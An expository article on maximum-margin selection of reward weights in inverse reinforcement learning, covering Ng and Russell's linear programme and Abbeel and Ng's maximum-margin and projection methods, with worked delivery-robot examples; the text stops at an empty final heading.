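# Maximum-margin selection of reward weights in inverse reinforcement learning

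## Reward weights, demonstrations and the weights that fit them

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. The goals are represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation the agent can be in, and the evidence is usually a set of demonstrations by someone who does the task well. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) first treated it formally in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes later uses, including a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert operator's recorded flights, and systems that predict taxi routes.

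A designer could in principle write the reward by hand instead of using demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving to explain why this is hard. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and avoids changing lanes too often, and a reward function has to specify exactly how much each of these matters relative to the others. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could confidently write down such a function.

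Demonstrating a behaviour is easier than writing a reward function for it, but many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Maximum-margin selection, one of the oldest ways to choose among them, picks the reward under which the demonstrator outperforms the alternatives by the largest amount. The rule has three main forms, which share the same few definitions: Ng and Russell's linear programme, Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin and projection methods, and maximum margin planning, which requires a larger lead over alternatives that are further from the demonstration.

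### What a policy is worth

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which models an agent that acts one step at a time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A delivery robot's state might record its location, the parcels it carries and the positions of pedestrians, and its actions might be to move, wait or hand over a parcel.

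A policy, written π, is a rule for acting. It assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action.

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1 now, after one step and after three steps add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.729 = 2.629. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The value of a policy is the discounted total reward it collects, averaged over the randomness in the starting state, the environment and the policy itself. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

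Most of the work on margins assumes a linear reward. The designer first chooses some features, which are measurable properties of a state, and collects them in a vector φ(s). The reward is then a weighted sum of the features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The weight vector w holds the numbers that turn features into reward, and it is the only unknown. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator had fifteen features, so learning the reward meant finding fifteen weights. Five features described the car's position across the road, including off the road on either side, and ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

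The reward must be linear in the features, but each feature can be any function of the state, including a nonlinear one. Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for every state-action pair would allow any reward. With a short list of features, however, no choice of w can express something the demonstrator cares about if none of the features depends on it.

The payoff of the linear form is a short formula for the value of a policy. Write s₀, s₁, s₂, … for the states the agent passes through and E for the average over chance:

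value of π = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)] = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π)

The second expression replaces R with the linear reward. The third moves w outside the average, which is possible because w is the same at every step and on every run. This leaves w multiplied by a vector, the feature expectations μ(π), whose entries are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent follows π. The feature expectations depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so a designer who has computed μ(π) once can find the policy's value under any weights by taking the dot product of w and μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every w.

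The learner can estimate the vector for the expert, the person or machine giving the demonstrations, by adding up the discounted features along each recorded run and averaging the sums over the runs. This estimate, μE, is the only information that Abbeel and Ng's margin methods use from the demonstrations.

Suppose an agent picks a policy at random at the start, π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, and follows it throughout. The feature expectations of this mixed policy are λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂), a point on the line segment between μ(π₁) and μ(π₂). Mixing several policies in this way can produce any point in the convex hull of their feature expectations.

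### The consistent set

Now suppose the expert's behaviour is optimal under some weight vector w. Then the expert does at least as well as any alternative policy π, so w·μE ≥ w·μ(π), or, with everything on one side,

w·(μE − μ(π)) ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the value gap, the amount by which the expert's value exceeds that of π under w. Each alternative gives one such inequality, which keeps only the weights on one side of a plane through the origin. The weights that satisfy every inequality form the consistent set, which contains all weight vectors under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same inequality to three further kinds of human feedback (a choice between two courses of action, a correction, and an emergency stop). Each kind yields a preferred and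 a less preferred course, and the weights must give the preferred course at least as much reward as the other.

In practice, nobody writes down all the inequalities, because even an environment with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, more than a million. Mixed policies need no inequalities of their own, because the value gap of a mixture is the weighted average of the gaps of its parts, which cannot be negative if none of those gaps is. But a learner that checks the expert against only some of the policies may keep weights that the full set of inequalities would rule out.

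Ng and Russell derived a stricter version, which Brown and Niekum (2018) restate in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It requires that, in every state, taking the expert's action be at least as good as taking any other action and then following the expert's policy. The two versions can differ because a policy can have the highest possible value and still choose badly in states it never reaches, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

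Brown and Niekum work through a grid of six cells, some white and some grey, with an exit in the top left corner and one weight for each colour. If the learner sees the whole optimal policy, the inequalities imply that both weights are negative and that grey is bad enough to justify a detour. A single demonstration from an unhelpful starting cell shows that grey is no better than white, but leaves open that the two are equally bad. A demonstration from the top right cell, where avoiding grey requires a longer path, would tell the learner as much as the full policy does. The size of the consistent set therefore depends on which choices the expert faced.

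### The delivery robot

In the example used throughout, a robot delivers parcels along a busy street, and its designer has chosen two features: parcels delivered on time and pedestrians given way. The expert's policy, E, has feature expectations (6, 4). The three alternative policies are A, which hurries and has (7, 2); B, which gives way so often that few parcels arrive on time and has (2, 6); and Z, which stands idle all day and has (0, 0).

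Each alternative gives one inequality.

- Against A, the difference is (6, 4) − (7, 2) = (−1, 2), so −w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0. Pedestrians must count at least half as much as parcels.
- Against B, the difference is (4, −2), so 4w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 0. Pedestrians may count at most twice as much as parcels.
- Against Z, the difference is (6, 4), so 6w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ 0.

The first two conditions together force both weights to be non-negative, which guarantees the third, so Z rules out no further weights. The consistent weights, drawn as arrows from the origin, are therefore exactly those that point between (2, 1) and (1, 2). The expert ties with A at the edge (2, 1), at 16 each, and with B at the edge (1, 2), at 14 each.

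Many rewards the expert might intend lie in that range. The expert may care somewhat more about parcels, with weights (4, 3), or somewhat more about pedestrians, with weights (3, 4).

| Policy | Parcels on time | Pedestrians given way | Value under (4, 3) | Value under (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (expert) | 6 | 4 | 36 | 34 |
| A | 7 | 2 | 34 | 29 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 26 | 30 |
| Z (idle) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

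E comes first in both columns, so an observer will see the expert behave the same way at this site in either case, however long they watch.

The columns do differ in second place, which goes to A under (4, 3) and to B under (3, 4). If the learner could ask the expert whether A or B is better, the answer would distinguish the two weight vectors. Larian and colleagues prove a similar general result: with unlimited feedback, comparisons between arbitrary pairs narrow the weights more than demonstrations do, because a demonstration reveals only the expert's first choice. They found the reverse when feedback is very limited, since one demonstration gives many inequalities and one comparison gives only one.

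### Zero, rescaling and direction

Two kinds of ambiguity arise in every problem of this type, whatever the demonstrations. First, the weight vector w = 0 is always consistent, because it makes every policy worth 0, so every value gap is 0 and every inequality holds. Arora and Doshi call such solutions highly degenerate, and the zero reward fits the idle robot as well as it fits the expert. Second, if w is consistent, so is every positive multiple of it, because scaling the weights scales each value gap by the same factor and leaves its sign unchanged. For example, if any one of (4, 3), (8, 6) and (0.4, 0.3) is in the delivery robot's set, all three are.

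A learner that returns w = 0 has learned nothing, because that reward gives an agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Multiplying the weights by a positive constant doesn't change behaviour, because it preserves the order of the policies at this site and at any other. But it can make value gaps arbitrarily large, so a rule that compares those gaps must first fix the size of w.

That leaves the direction of w, which differs among the weights that fit the demonstrations. A lack of data does not explain the difference. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, credits Russell with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

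How precisely a learner must identify the reward depends on how the reward will be used. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in all possible tasks if and only if they differ by the same constant in every state. The condition is this strict because their tasks may add known rewards to the unknown one, which makes the scale of the unknown reward matter. For example, a robot with doubled weights would turn down a bonus that the original robot would accept. When tasks add no such rewards, the learner needs to find only the direction of the weight vector.

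### A second site

The ambiguity does no harm at the demonstrated site. Any weights strictly inside the consistent range make E the best policy there, so a robot that optimises them will act as the expert does. Skalse and Abate likewise conclude that, under the standard models of how a demonstrator acts, the ambiguity is harmless while the learned reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but the reward is not guaranteed to carry over to a new one.

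But people learn rewards largely so that they can carry over to new environments. Arora and Doshi repeat Russell's argument that a small change in the environment can make a policy useless, while the goals behind it stay the same. An engineer who only wanted the robot to travel the same street again could copy the expert's actions without learning a reward.

Suppose the robot moves to a second site where it has two options. Policy P has feature expectations (1, 0), meaning one more parcel on time and nobody given way to. Policy Q has (0, 1). Under weights (4, 3), P is worth 4 and Q is worth 3, so the robot chooses P. Under (3, 4) it chooses Q. If the intended weights were (4, 3) and the learner settled on (3, 4), the robot would choose an option worth 3 to the expert instead of one worth 4, a loss of a quarter. The choice depends on whether w₁ or w₂ is larger, and the demonstrations don't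 determine this because the line where they are equal runs exactly through the middle of the consistent range.

Larian and colleagues describe two gridworlds with the same two features and the same true reward but different layouts. Every weight vector that fits the first also fits the second, but some that fit the second fail in the first, so a learner taught only in the second can go wrong when it moves to the first. They also ran an experiment with fifty small grids, ten of which the learner never saw during teaching. In every run, the learner chose its weights by Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin rule. When the feedback came from grids picked at random, the learned reward lost value on the ten unseen grids. The loss fell to zero when a teacher who knew the true reward used the same number of queries but picked grids and feedback to cover as many different inequalities as possible. Such teachers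 are rare outside experiments, and the learner usually has to choose some w from whatever range its demonstrations leave.

### The margin, borrowed from classification

Ng and Russell suggested preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the others, and Abbeel and Ng made the link to classification explicit. A linear classifier divides two groups of points, such as healthy and diseased samples, with a flat plane. If one plane separates them, many will. The support vector machine, a standard method, picks the plane farthest from the nearest points on either side. The aim is for new points to fall on the correct side too.

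In inverse reinforcement learning, the points to be separated are feature expectations. A plane separates the expert's vector μE from those of the alternatives, and w is perpendicular to that plane. With the size of w held fixed, the margin is the smallest gap in value between the expert and any alternative on a stated list. The maximum-margin rule picks the w that maximizes it.

Dividing the robot's weights (4, 3) and (3, 4) by 5 gives each vector length 1. Under (4, 3)/5, the expert leads A by 0.4, B by 2 and Z by 7.2, so the margin is 0.4. Under (3, 4)/5, the leads are 1, 0.8 and 6.8, so the margin is 0.8. Of these two candidates, the rule selects (3, 4), so the robot will choose Q at the second site.

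## Choosing a reward by linear programming

Ng and Russell's own rule adds the value gaps together instead of using only the smallest one. They designed it as a linear programme, which maximizes a weighted sum of unknown numbers while keeping other weighted sums of them within limits. Standard software solves linear programmes quickly, even with thousands of unknowns. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* has versions for a learner that knows the expert's whole policy in a small environment, for environments with too many states to list, and for a learner that has only recorded runs.

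### When a known policy is optimal

In a small environment, the designer needs no features. The reward is a list R with one number per state, which is the same as a linear reward with one feature for each state, so R serves as the weight vector w.

Number the actions so that the expert's action in every state is a₁. For each action a, let P_a be the table whose row i gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a in state i. Let V list the value of following the expert's policy from each state. That value is the reward in the state plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

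V = R + γP_a₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse always exists because γ is below 1. The inverse equals I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, so its entry in row i and column j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j when the expert starts in state i.

Ng and Russell's stricter condition compares the expert's action in each state i with any other action a, taken once before a return to the expert's policy. The agent collects the same reward in state i either way, so only the average value of the next state matters, and row i of P_a₁V must be at least as large as row i of P_aV. Substituting the formula for V turns this into inequalities on R:

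(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁.

The action gap in state i is the left-hand side of row i. An environment with ten states and four actions has only thirty action gaps to check.

In a small example, the delivery robot moves along a row of three squares: a depot, a stretch of street and a customer's door. It can go forward or back, and a move off either end leaves it where it is. The expert always goes forward, so it stays at the door once it gets there. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and the rewards for the three squares are R_D, R_S and R_C.

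| Square | Value of the expert's policy | Action gap over going back |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | R_D + 0.5R_S + 0.5R_C | 0.5R_S + 0.5R_C − R_D |
| Street | R_S + R_C | 1.5R_C − 0.5R_S − R_D |
| Customer | 2R_C | R_C − R_S |

The expert is optimal under every R that makes all three gaps zero or more. Any reward that is the same in every square, including zero, does this because the robot collects the same total wherever it goes. Juneja (2020), a student's review of the paper, calls such rewards uninformative, and the programme needs a criterion for avoiding them.

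### What the programme maximizes

That reason comes from the objective:

maximize Σᵢ (smallest action gap in state i) − λ‖R‖₁

subject to every action gap being at least 0 and every reward lying between −Rmax and Rmax.

The smallest action gap in a state is the difference in value between the expert's action and the next-best action there. Zero and constant rewards make this gap 0 in every state, so any reward with a positive sum of these gaps scores higher when λ is small. The inequalities keep the expert optimal while the programme increases the sum.

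Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that Rmax determines the size of the non-zero rewards but not which rewards are non-zero, so a designer can pick any positive value for it.

The last term, ‖R‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and λ is the penalty per unit. The term favours rewards that are zero in most states, on the view that simpler explanations of the expert's behaviour are better. Nothing in the demonstrations supports that view or determines λ. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes both the gap criterion and the preference for sparse rewards as choices that Ng and Russell made to get a unique solution.

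Some accounts of the programme count only the expert's lead over the next-best action, but *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a set of lecture slides (Parr, 2024), adds up the expert's lead over every other action. The difference matters when a state offers some absurd option. If the robot could also drive into the road, a reward that made the road terrible would score well under the summed version, even if it barely separated the expert's action from the sensible alternative. Under the next-best version, the road no longer affects the score once another action is the closest competitor.

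### Turning it into a linear programme

As written, the objective is not linear, because it contains a minimum and an absolute value. The standard way to turn the problem into a linear programme is to add unknowns.

1. For each state i, add an unknown tᵢ and require tᵢ to be no larger than the action gap for each alternative action.
2. Put the sum of the tᵢ in the objective in place of the minimums. If the gaps in a state are 3 and 5, then tᵢ can be at most 3, and the maximization pushes it up to 3, which is the minimum.
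3. For each state, add an unknown uᵢ and require −uᵢ ≤ Rᵢ ≤ uᵢ. Put −λ times the sum of the uᵢ in the objective. Because each uᵢ now costs something, the solution makes it as small as it can, which is |Rᵢ|.
4. Keep the optimality inequalities and the limits on R, which are already linear.

The second step works only because the programme maximizes the minimums. If it minimized them, it could lower the tᵢ without limit.

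Zhu and colleagues handle the minimums the same way and leave the absolute values to a software package. Apart from the absolute values, their programme has 2mk inequalities for m states and k actions. Their test problem is a 16-by-16 grid with five actions, so it needs 2,560. A desktop processor solved it in 1.65 seconds, and the answer was close to the reward that generated the expert's policy. They value the method mainly because it is reproducible. Most later methods search for a local optimum and can reach different answers from different starting points, which is awkward for a neuroscientist who wants to base further experiments on an animal's estimated reward.

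### What λ decides

On the strip of three squares, the action gaps add up to 3R_C − R_S − 2R_D. Raising the customer's reward by one unit adds 3 to this total, lowering the depot's adds 2, and lowering the street's adds 1. The penalty subtracts λ for each of these changes, so a square gets a nonzero reward only if its contribution exceeds λ. With Rmax = 1, the programme returns the following rewards.

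| λ | Depot | Street | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| between 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| between 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expert goes forward under each of the first three rewards, so a designer could not use any recording of the robot on this strip to choose λ.

Zhu and colleagues prove that there is always a threshold for λ above which R = 0 is optimal, which is 3 here. They suggest setting λ just below it to get the simplest nonzero reward, and finding the threshold by bisection. Each step solves the programme with λ in the middle of a range, then keeps the lower half if the answer is zero and the upper half if it isn't. On the strip this procedure always puts the whole reward at the customer's door, so if the expert also dislikes blocking the depot, it will miss that preference.

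*Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the field in The Gradient, reproduces results from Ng and Russell's experiments. In one problem, only a single state had a reward, and their estimate became simpler as λ rose. A preference for few non-zero rewards is bound to help in such a problem, so the result is weak evidence that it helps when rewards are spread over many states, as a driver's or a delivery robot's would be.

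The table also contains only −1, 0 and 1. The inequalities of a linear programme enclose a flat-sided region, and if the programme has a best solution, it has one at a corner of that region, where enough of the inequalities hold with equality to fix every unknown. On the strip, each reward is therefore at a limit or at zero, so a true reward of −0.3 for the street could never appear in the table, whatever λ the designer chose. The solution also jumps as λ changes, with the depot's reward going from −1 at λ = 1.9 to 0 at λ = 2.1.

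### States the expert never enters

Suppose every recorded run starts on the street. The expert goes to the customer's door and stays there, so it never visits the depot. The objective still weights the depot's action gap as heavily as the gaps at the street and the door.

Whether the learned reward penalizes the depot or the street can depend on how much weight the designer gives to a choice the expert never faced. With λ = 1.25, the table gives the depot −1 and the street 0. If the designer drops the depot's gap from the sum and keeps everything else, the total becomes 2.5R_C − 1.5R_S − R_D, and the programme gives the street −1 and the depot 0.

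The programme also requires the expert's action at the depot, which a learner with only recordings must get some other way. An expert that changes goals along the way also causes difficulty, because it may go left through a square on one trip and right on the next. Zhu and colleagues note that no single useful reward makes such behaviour optimal in all states, and that the programme is then likely to return R = 0.

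Zhu and colleagues address this by cutting the recording into pieces, one for each goal, and solving a separate programme for each piece that covers only the states visited in it. They tested the method on a simulated snake that chases a moving reward around a grid of 48 by 48 squares. The recording had 2,022 moves, and the reward changed place 48 times. In every piece, the square with the highest estimated reward was the true one. The test was easy, though, because they supplied the points at which to cut, and a piece that ends when the snake reaches its target largely reveals the target. Because the programme leaves out unvisited squares, it also ignores the chance that a move leads to one of them and assigns no rewards there, so it can't be used to infer what the expert was avoiding.

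### Too many states to list

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a designer can't list a reward for each state. Without some restriction, the learner would have to search over all possible functions of the state, so Ng and Russell used a linear reward.

After this change, the value of the expert's policy from any state is linear in w, and so is each action gap. The optimality condition is therefore still a set of linear inequalities in w, but there are now infinitely many, one for each pair of state and alternative action.

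Two changes make the problem solvable. The learner checks the inequalities only at a sample of states, so it can miss a state where the expert's behaviour would have ruled out the weights it chose. It also penalises violations of the inequalities instead of forbidding them, because the features may leave out something the expert cares about. For example, if the delivery robot's expert takes a longer route to avoid a school, there may be no useful weights under which the detour is optimal, and a strict programme would return either no weights or all zeros. With a penalty, the programme can accept a few negative gaps and still choose weights that explain the rest of the behaviour. A limit on the size of the weights replaces Rmax.

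### Learning from recorded runs

The version for recorded runs doesn't need the expert's policy or a table of transition probabilities. It needs recordings and a simulator in which the learner can try out other policies. Its gaps are the value gaps of whole policies, measured from the starting state, and the learner builds the list of alternatives as it goes along:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations μE from the recordings, and start the list with one policy, usually a random one.
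2. Estimate the feature expectations of each policy on the list by simulation.
3. Choose the weights that maximize the sum of the value gaps over the list, with each weight between −1 and 1. A negative gap counts double.
4. Find the best policy under those weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, add it to the list and return to step 2. Stop when the new policy is close enough to the expert, or after a fixed number of rounds.

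Step 3 is also a linear programme. Counting negative gaps double means replacing each gap x with the smaller of x and 2x, and the extra unknowns used for the action gaps handle that minimum too.

Step 4 guides the method by finding the best policy under the current weights, which most clearly shows what is wrong with them. If the robot's weights make hurrying too attractive, the new policy will hurry, and the next round has to find weights under which the expert scores higher than that policy. But each round requires the learner to solve a full reinforcement learning problem and simulate the result. Parr calls the original algorithm "not very practical/efficient but still important first step".

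With four policies to choose from at the delivery robot's site, the procedure is short enough to work through by hand. The value gap is −w₁ + 2w₂ against policy A, which hurries, and 4w₁ − 2w₂ against policy B, which gives way too often.

If the list starts with B, the programme maximizes 4w₁ − 2w₂ and returns (1, −1), which penalizes giving way to a pedestrian. Under those weights, A is worth 7 − 2 = 5 and the expert only 6 − 4 = 2. A is the best of the four, so it joins the list.

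The sum is now (−w₁ + 2w₂) + (4w₁ − 2w₂) = 3w₁, so the pedestrian weight w₂ cancels out. The programme sets w₁ = 1, and every w₂ from 0.5 to the limit of 1 gives the same sum while keeping both gaps at zero or above.

| Weights | Gap over A | Gap over B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0.75) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All three rows are equally good solutions, so the result depends on the solver. Some solvers move from corner to corner and will return (1, 0.5) or (1, 1), while others approach through the middle of the region and may return something in between. At (1, 0.5), on the edge of the consistent set, the expert only ties with A. A robot that optimizes those weights could hurry past half the pedestrians the expert gives way to and still score as well as the expert under the learned reward. These weights are optimal under the sum criterion because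 a large lead over B makes up for having no lead over A.

Adding the idle policy Z, whose gap is 6w₁ + 4w₂, brings the sum to 9w₁ + 4w₂, and the programme returns (1, 1). The gaps are then 1 over A, 2 over B and 10 over Z. Z rules out none of the weights that A and B allow, but it determines the solution because a criterion that adds gaps gives the most influence to the alternative that loses by the most.

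Whether Z is on the list depends on the starting policy. If the procedure starts from Z, the first round returns (1, 1), the expert's policy is the best of the four under those weights, and the procedure stops. If it starts from B, Z never joins the list, because none of the weights found along the way make idleness the best policy. The same demonstrations can therefore lead to (1, 1) from one starting policy and (1, 0.5) from another. At the second site, a robot with weights (1, 1) is indifferent between P (the extra parcel) and Q (giving way to the pedestrian), while a robot with weights (1, 0.5) chooses P.

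The sum criterion also selects different weights from the smallest-gap margin. When the candidates (4, 3) and (3, 4) are scaled to the same length, the smallest gap is larger for (3, 4), which leads to Q. The gaps over A and B add up to 2.4 for (4, 3) and 1.8 for (3, 4), and including Z raises the sums to 9.6 and 8.6. The sum is larger for (4, 3) in both cases, so maximizing it leads to P.

The form of the limit on w also matters. If the designer limits the length of the weight vector instead of each weight separately, maximizing the sum 9w₁ + 4w₂ pulls the weights towards the direction (9, 4). This direction is just outside the consistent range, so A would beat the expert there. The double penalty stops the weights at the edge of the range, in the direction (2, 1), where A again ties with the expert.

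### When a gap of zero is too small

A tie between the expert's action and another action is fragile when the learner has only estimates of the transition probabilities. If the estimates are slightly wrong, the expert's action may be worse than the other under the true probabilities, and then the learned reward doesn't produce the expert's behaviour.

Komanduru and Honorio prevent this with a different programme, which minimises ‖R‖₁ while requiring every action gap to be at least 1. The zero reward fails this requirement, so the programme needs neither Rmax nor λ. On the strip of three squares, it assigns 1 to the customer, 0 to the street and −0.5 to the depot, with gaps of 1 at the depot, 2 on the street and 1 at the door. None of the rewards in the table of λ values has these proportions, though the expert's behaviour is the same under all of them but the last.

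Komanduru and Honorio's programme works only if some reward makes the expert strictly better than every alternative action in every state. Let β be the smallest action gap under such a reward, scaled so that ‖R‖₁ = 1. They prove that if every estimated entry of (P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ is within β/2 of its true value, the reward their programme returns makes the expert's policy truly optimal. On the strip, the largest possible β is 2/3, so each entry can be off by up to 1/3. The number of samples needed grows with 1/β², so halving β quadruples it. When β is zero, no finite amount of data is guaranteed to be enough.

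They compared the two programmes on thirty randomly generated environments with five states and five actions, and again with seven of each. The learner estimated the transition probabilities from simulated runs, and a trial counted as a success if the expert's policy was optimal under the learned reward and the true probabilities. Their programme reached a 100% success rate soon after the number of samples passed what the proof requires. Ng and Russell's programme did far worse with the same estimates.

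The result fits the explanation from ties, since Ng and Russell's inequalities require only gaps of zero or more. However, the test is narrow. The environments were tiny, with β at about 0.0032, and γ was 0.1, so a reward two steps away counted for a hundredth of an immediate one. Success also meant reproducing the expert's policy in the same environment, which many rewards can do, so the comparison doesn't show which programme came closer to the expert's own reward.

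## Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin and projection methods

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 methods search for a policy that performs about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even if the learner never recovers that reward.

Matching the expert's feature expectations achieves this. Let w* be the intended weights, scaled so that their absolute values add up to at most 1, and let π̃ be a learned policy. The difference in value between π̃ and the expert is

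|w*·μ(π̃) − w*·μE| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ × ‖μ(π̃) − μE‖₂ ≤ ‖μ(π̃) − μE‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector. The first inequality holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and the second because w* has length at most 1. So if the feature expectations of π̃ are within a distance ε of the expert's, the two policies differ in value by at most ε, whatever w* is. The learner doesn't need to know w*. It only needs some way of searching for a policy that matches, and it uses weights of its own choosing to steer the search.

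### The search

The maximum-margin method builds up a list of policies:

1. Pick a first policy at random, estimate its feature expectations by simulation, and put it on the list.
2. Among all weight vectors of length at most 1, find the w that maximizes the expert's smallest value gap over the policies on the list. Call that smallest gap t.
3. Stop if t ≤ ε.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy under w by ordinary reinforcement learning, estimate its feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

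Step 2 is a small optimization problem with t as an extra unknown:

maximize t over t and w
subject to w·μE ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + t for every policy πⱼ on the list, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

Ng and Russell used nearly the same loop for recorded runs, but they added up the gaps and limited each weight separately. Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin method uses only the smallest gap and limits the length of w. That limit is curved, so a linear programme cannot express it, and the learner needs a quadratic programming solver or support vector machine software.

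When the loop stops, for every weight vector w of length 1, including the intended one, at least one policy on the list has a value under w of at least the expert's minus ε. But the learner does not know which policy that is for the intended w. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer try out the policies and choose one. Alternatively, a second quadratic programme finds the mixture of the listed policies whose feature expectations are nearest to μE, and the agent follows that mixture. With k features, a mixture of at most k + 1 policies is always enough, so their driving simulator, which has 15 features, needs at most 16.

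### The margin as a distance

The largest margin t is the distance from μE to the convex hull of the listed policies' feature expectations. This hull is the set of feature expectations that mixtures of those policies can achieve. If m is the point of the hull nearest to μE, the best w points from m towards μE.

The margin t can't exceed this distance. For any w of length 1, the expert's lead over the mixture m is w·(μE − m), which is at most the distance from m to μE. That lead is a weighted average of the expert's leads over the policies in the mixture, so the smallest of those leads is also at most this distance.

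The w that points from m to μE reaches this limit. With this w, the expert's lead over m is exactly the distance between m and μE, and its lead over every listed policy is at least as large. If the lead over some listed policy were smaller, that policy would lie further than m in the direction of μE. A small step from m towards it would then give a mixture closer to μE, which is impossible because m is already the nearest one.

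The policies that make up m all score exactly t below the expert. These are the support policies, and deleting every other policy from the list would not change w. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, use von Neumann's minimax theorem to prove the corresponding result for the set of all policies. They treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights, and the outcome is the same whichever player moves first.

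In the delivery robot example, the expert has feature expectations (6, 4), and the alternative policies are A (7, 2), B (2, 6) and Z (0, 0). Suppose the randomly chosen first policy is B. The table lists the weights as μE − m, and dividing them by t gives the vector of length 1 that the quadratic programme returns.

| Round | Policies on the list | Nearest point m | Weights μE − m | t | Best policy under these weights |
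|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | (2, 6) | (4, −2) | 4.47 | A |
| 2 | B, A | (5.41, 3.27) | (0.59, 0.73) | 0.94 | E |
| 3 | B, A, E | (6, 4) | (0, 0) | 0 | stop |

In round 1, the only information is that the expert differs from B, so the weights penalize giving way to pedestrians. Under these weights, A is worth 24 and the expert's policy is worth 16. In round 2, the hull is the line segment from B to A, and the nearest point to the expert is a mixture that follows A with probability 28/41 and B otherwise. The exact weights are (24/41, 30/41), which point in the direction (4, 5). Under (4, 5), the expert's policy is worth 44, A and B are worth 38 each, and idling is worth 0. The planner therefore returns the expert's policy, and the distance falls to zero.

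The weights from round 3 carry no information. Once the list contains a policy with the expert's feature expectations, the expert's margin over that policy is zero for every w, so the maximum t is 0. Every consistent w attains this maximum, and so does w = 0.

### Replacing the quadratic programme with a projection

Abbeel and Ng's projection method does without the quadratic programme. Instead of the whole hull it keeps one point in it, μ̄, which starts at the feature expectations of the first policy. In each round, the weights are w = μE − μ̄ and t is the length of w. The planner finds the best policy π under w, and the learner moves μ̄ to the point nearest to μE on the line through μ̄ and μ(π):

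μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ(π) − μ̄), with α = (μ(π) − μ̄)·(μE − μ̄) / ‖μ(π) − μ̄‖₂²

Finding the nearest point on a line takes two dot products and a division. Finding it on a hull is harder because the solver also has to determine which policies belong in the mixture and in what proportions. The number α is the probability that the new mixture follows π; otherwise, it follows the old mixture.

The hull of two policies is a line segment, so on the run from B the projection method gives the same weights as the maximum-margin method. The methods can first differ at the third policy. Take three policies F, G and H whose feature expectations, measured from the expert's, are (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The expert's feature expectations are halfway between those of G and H, as they would be if the expert chose G or H with equal probability at the start of each day. Both methods start from F with weights (2,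 0), under which G and H tie, and suppose the planner returns G. Both then move to the midpoint of F and G, and the new weights (1, −1) make H the best policy.

| Round | Distance t, maximum-margin method | Distance t, projection method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 4 | finished | 0.53 |
| 5 | finished | 0.46 |

The maximum-margin method finds that an even mixture of G and H matches the expert exactly. The projection method can only mix H with its current point, half of which comes from F. It then alternates between G and H, reducing F's share a little each time.

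Zahavy and colleagues recognized the projection method as an instance of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, published in 1956, which minimizes a function over a convex set by solving a series of linear problems. Here the function is the squared distance to μE, and each linear problem is an ordinary planning problem. The method therefore takes little computation even though the set of all feature expectations can have a corner for every deterministic policy. The connection to Frank–Wolfe also suggested a remedy for the zigzag, an "away step" that takes probability off a policy that no longer helps. In the example, replacing the third round's move with an away step from F would reduce the distance from 0.63 to 0.28 instead of 0.53.

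### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

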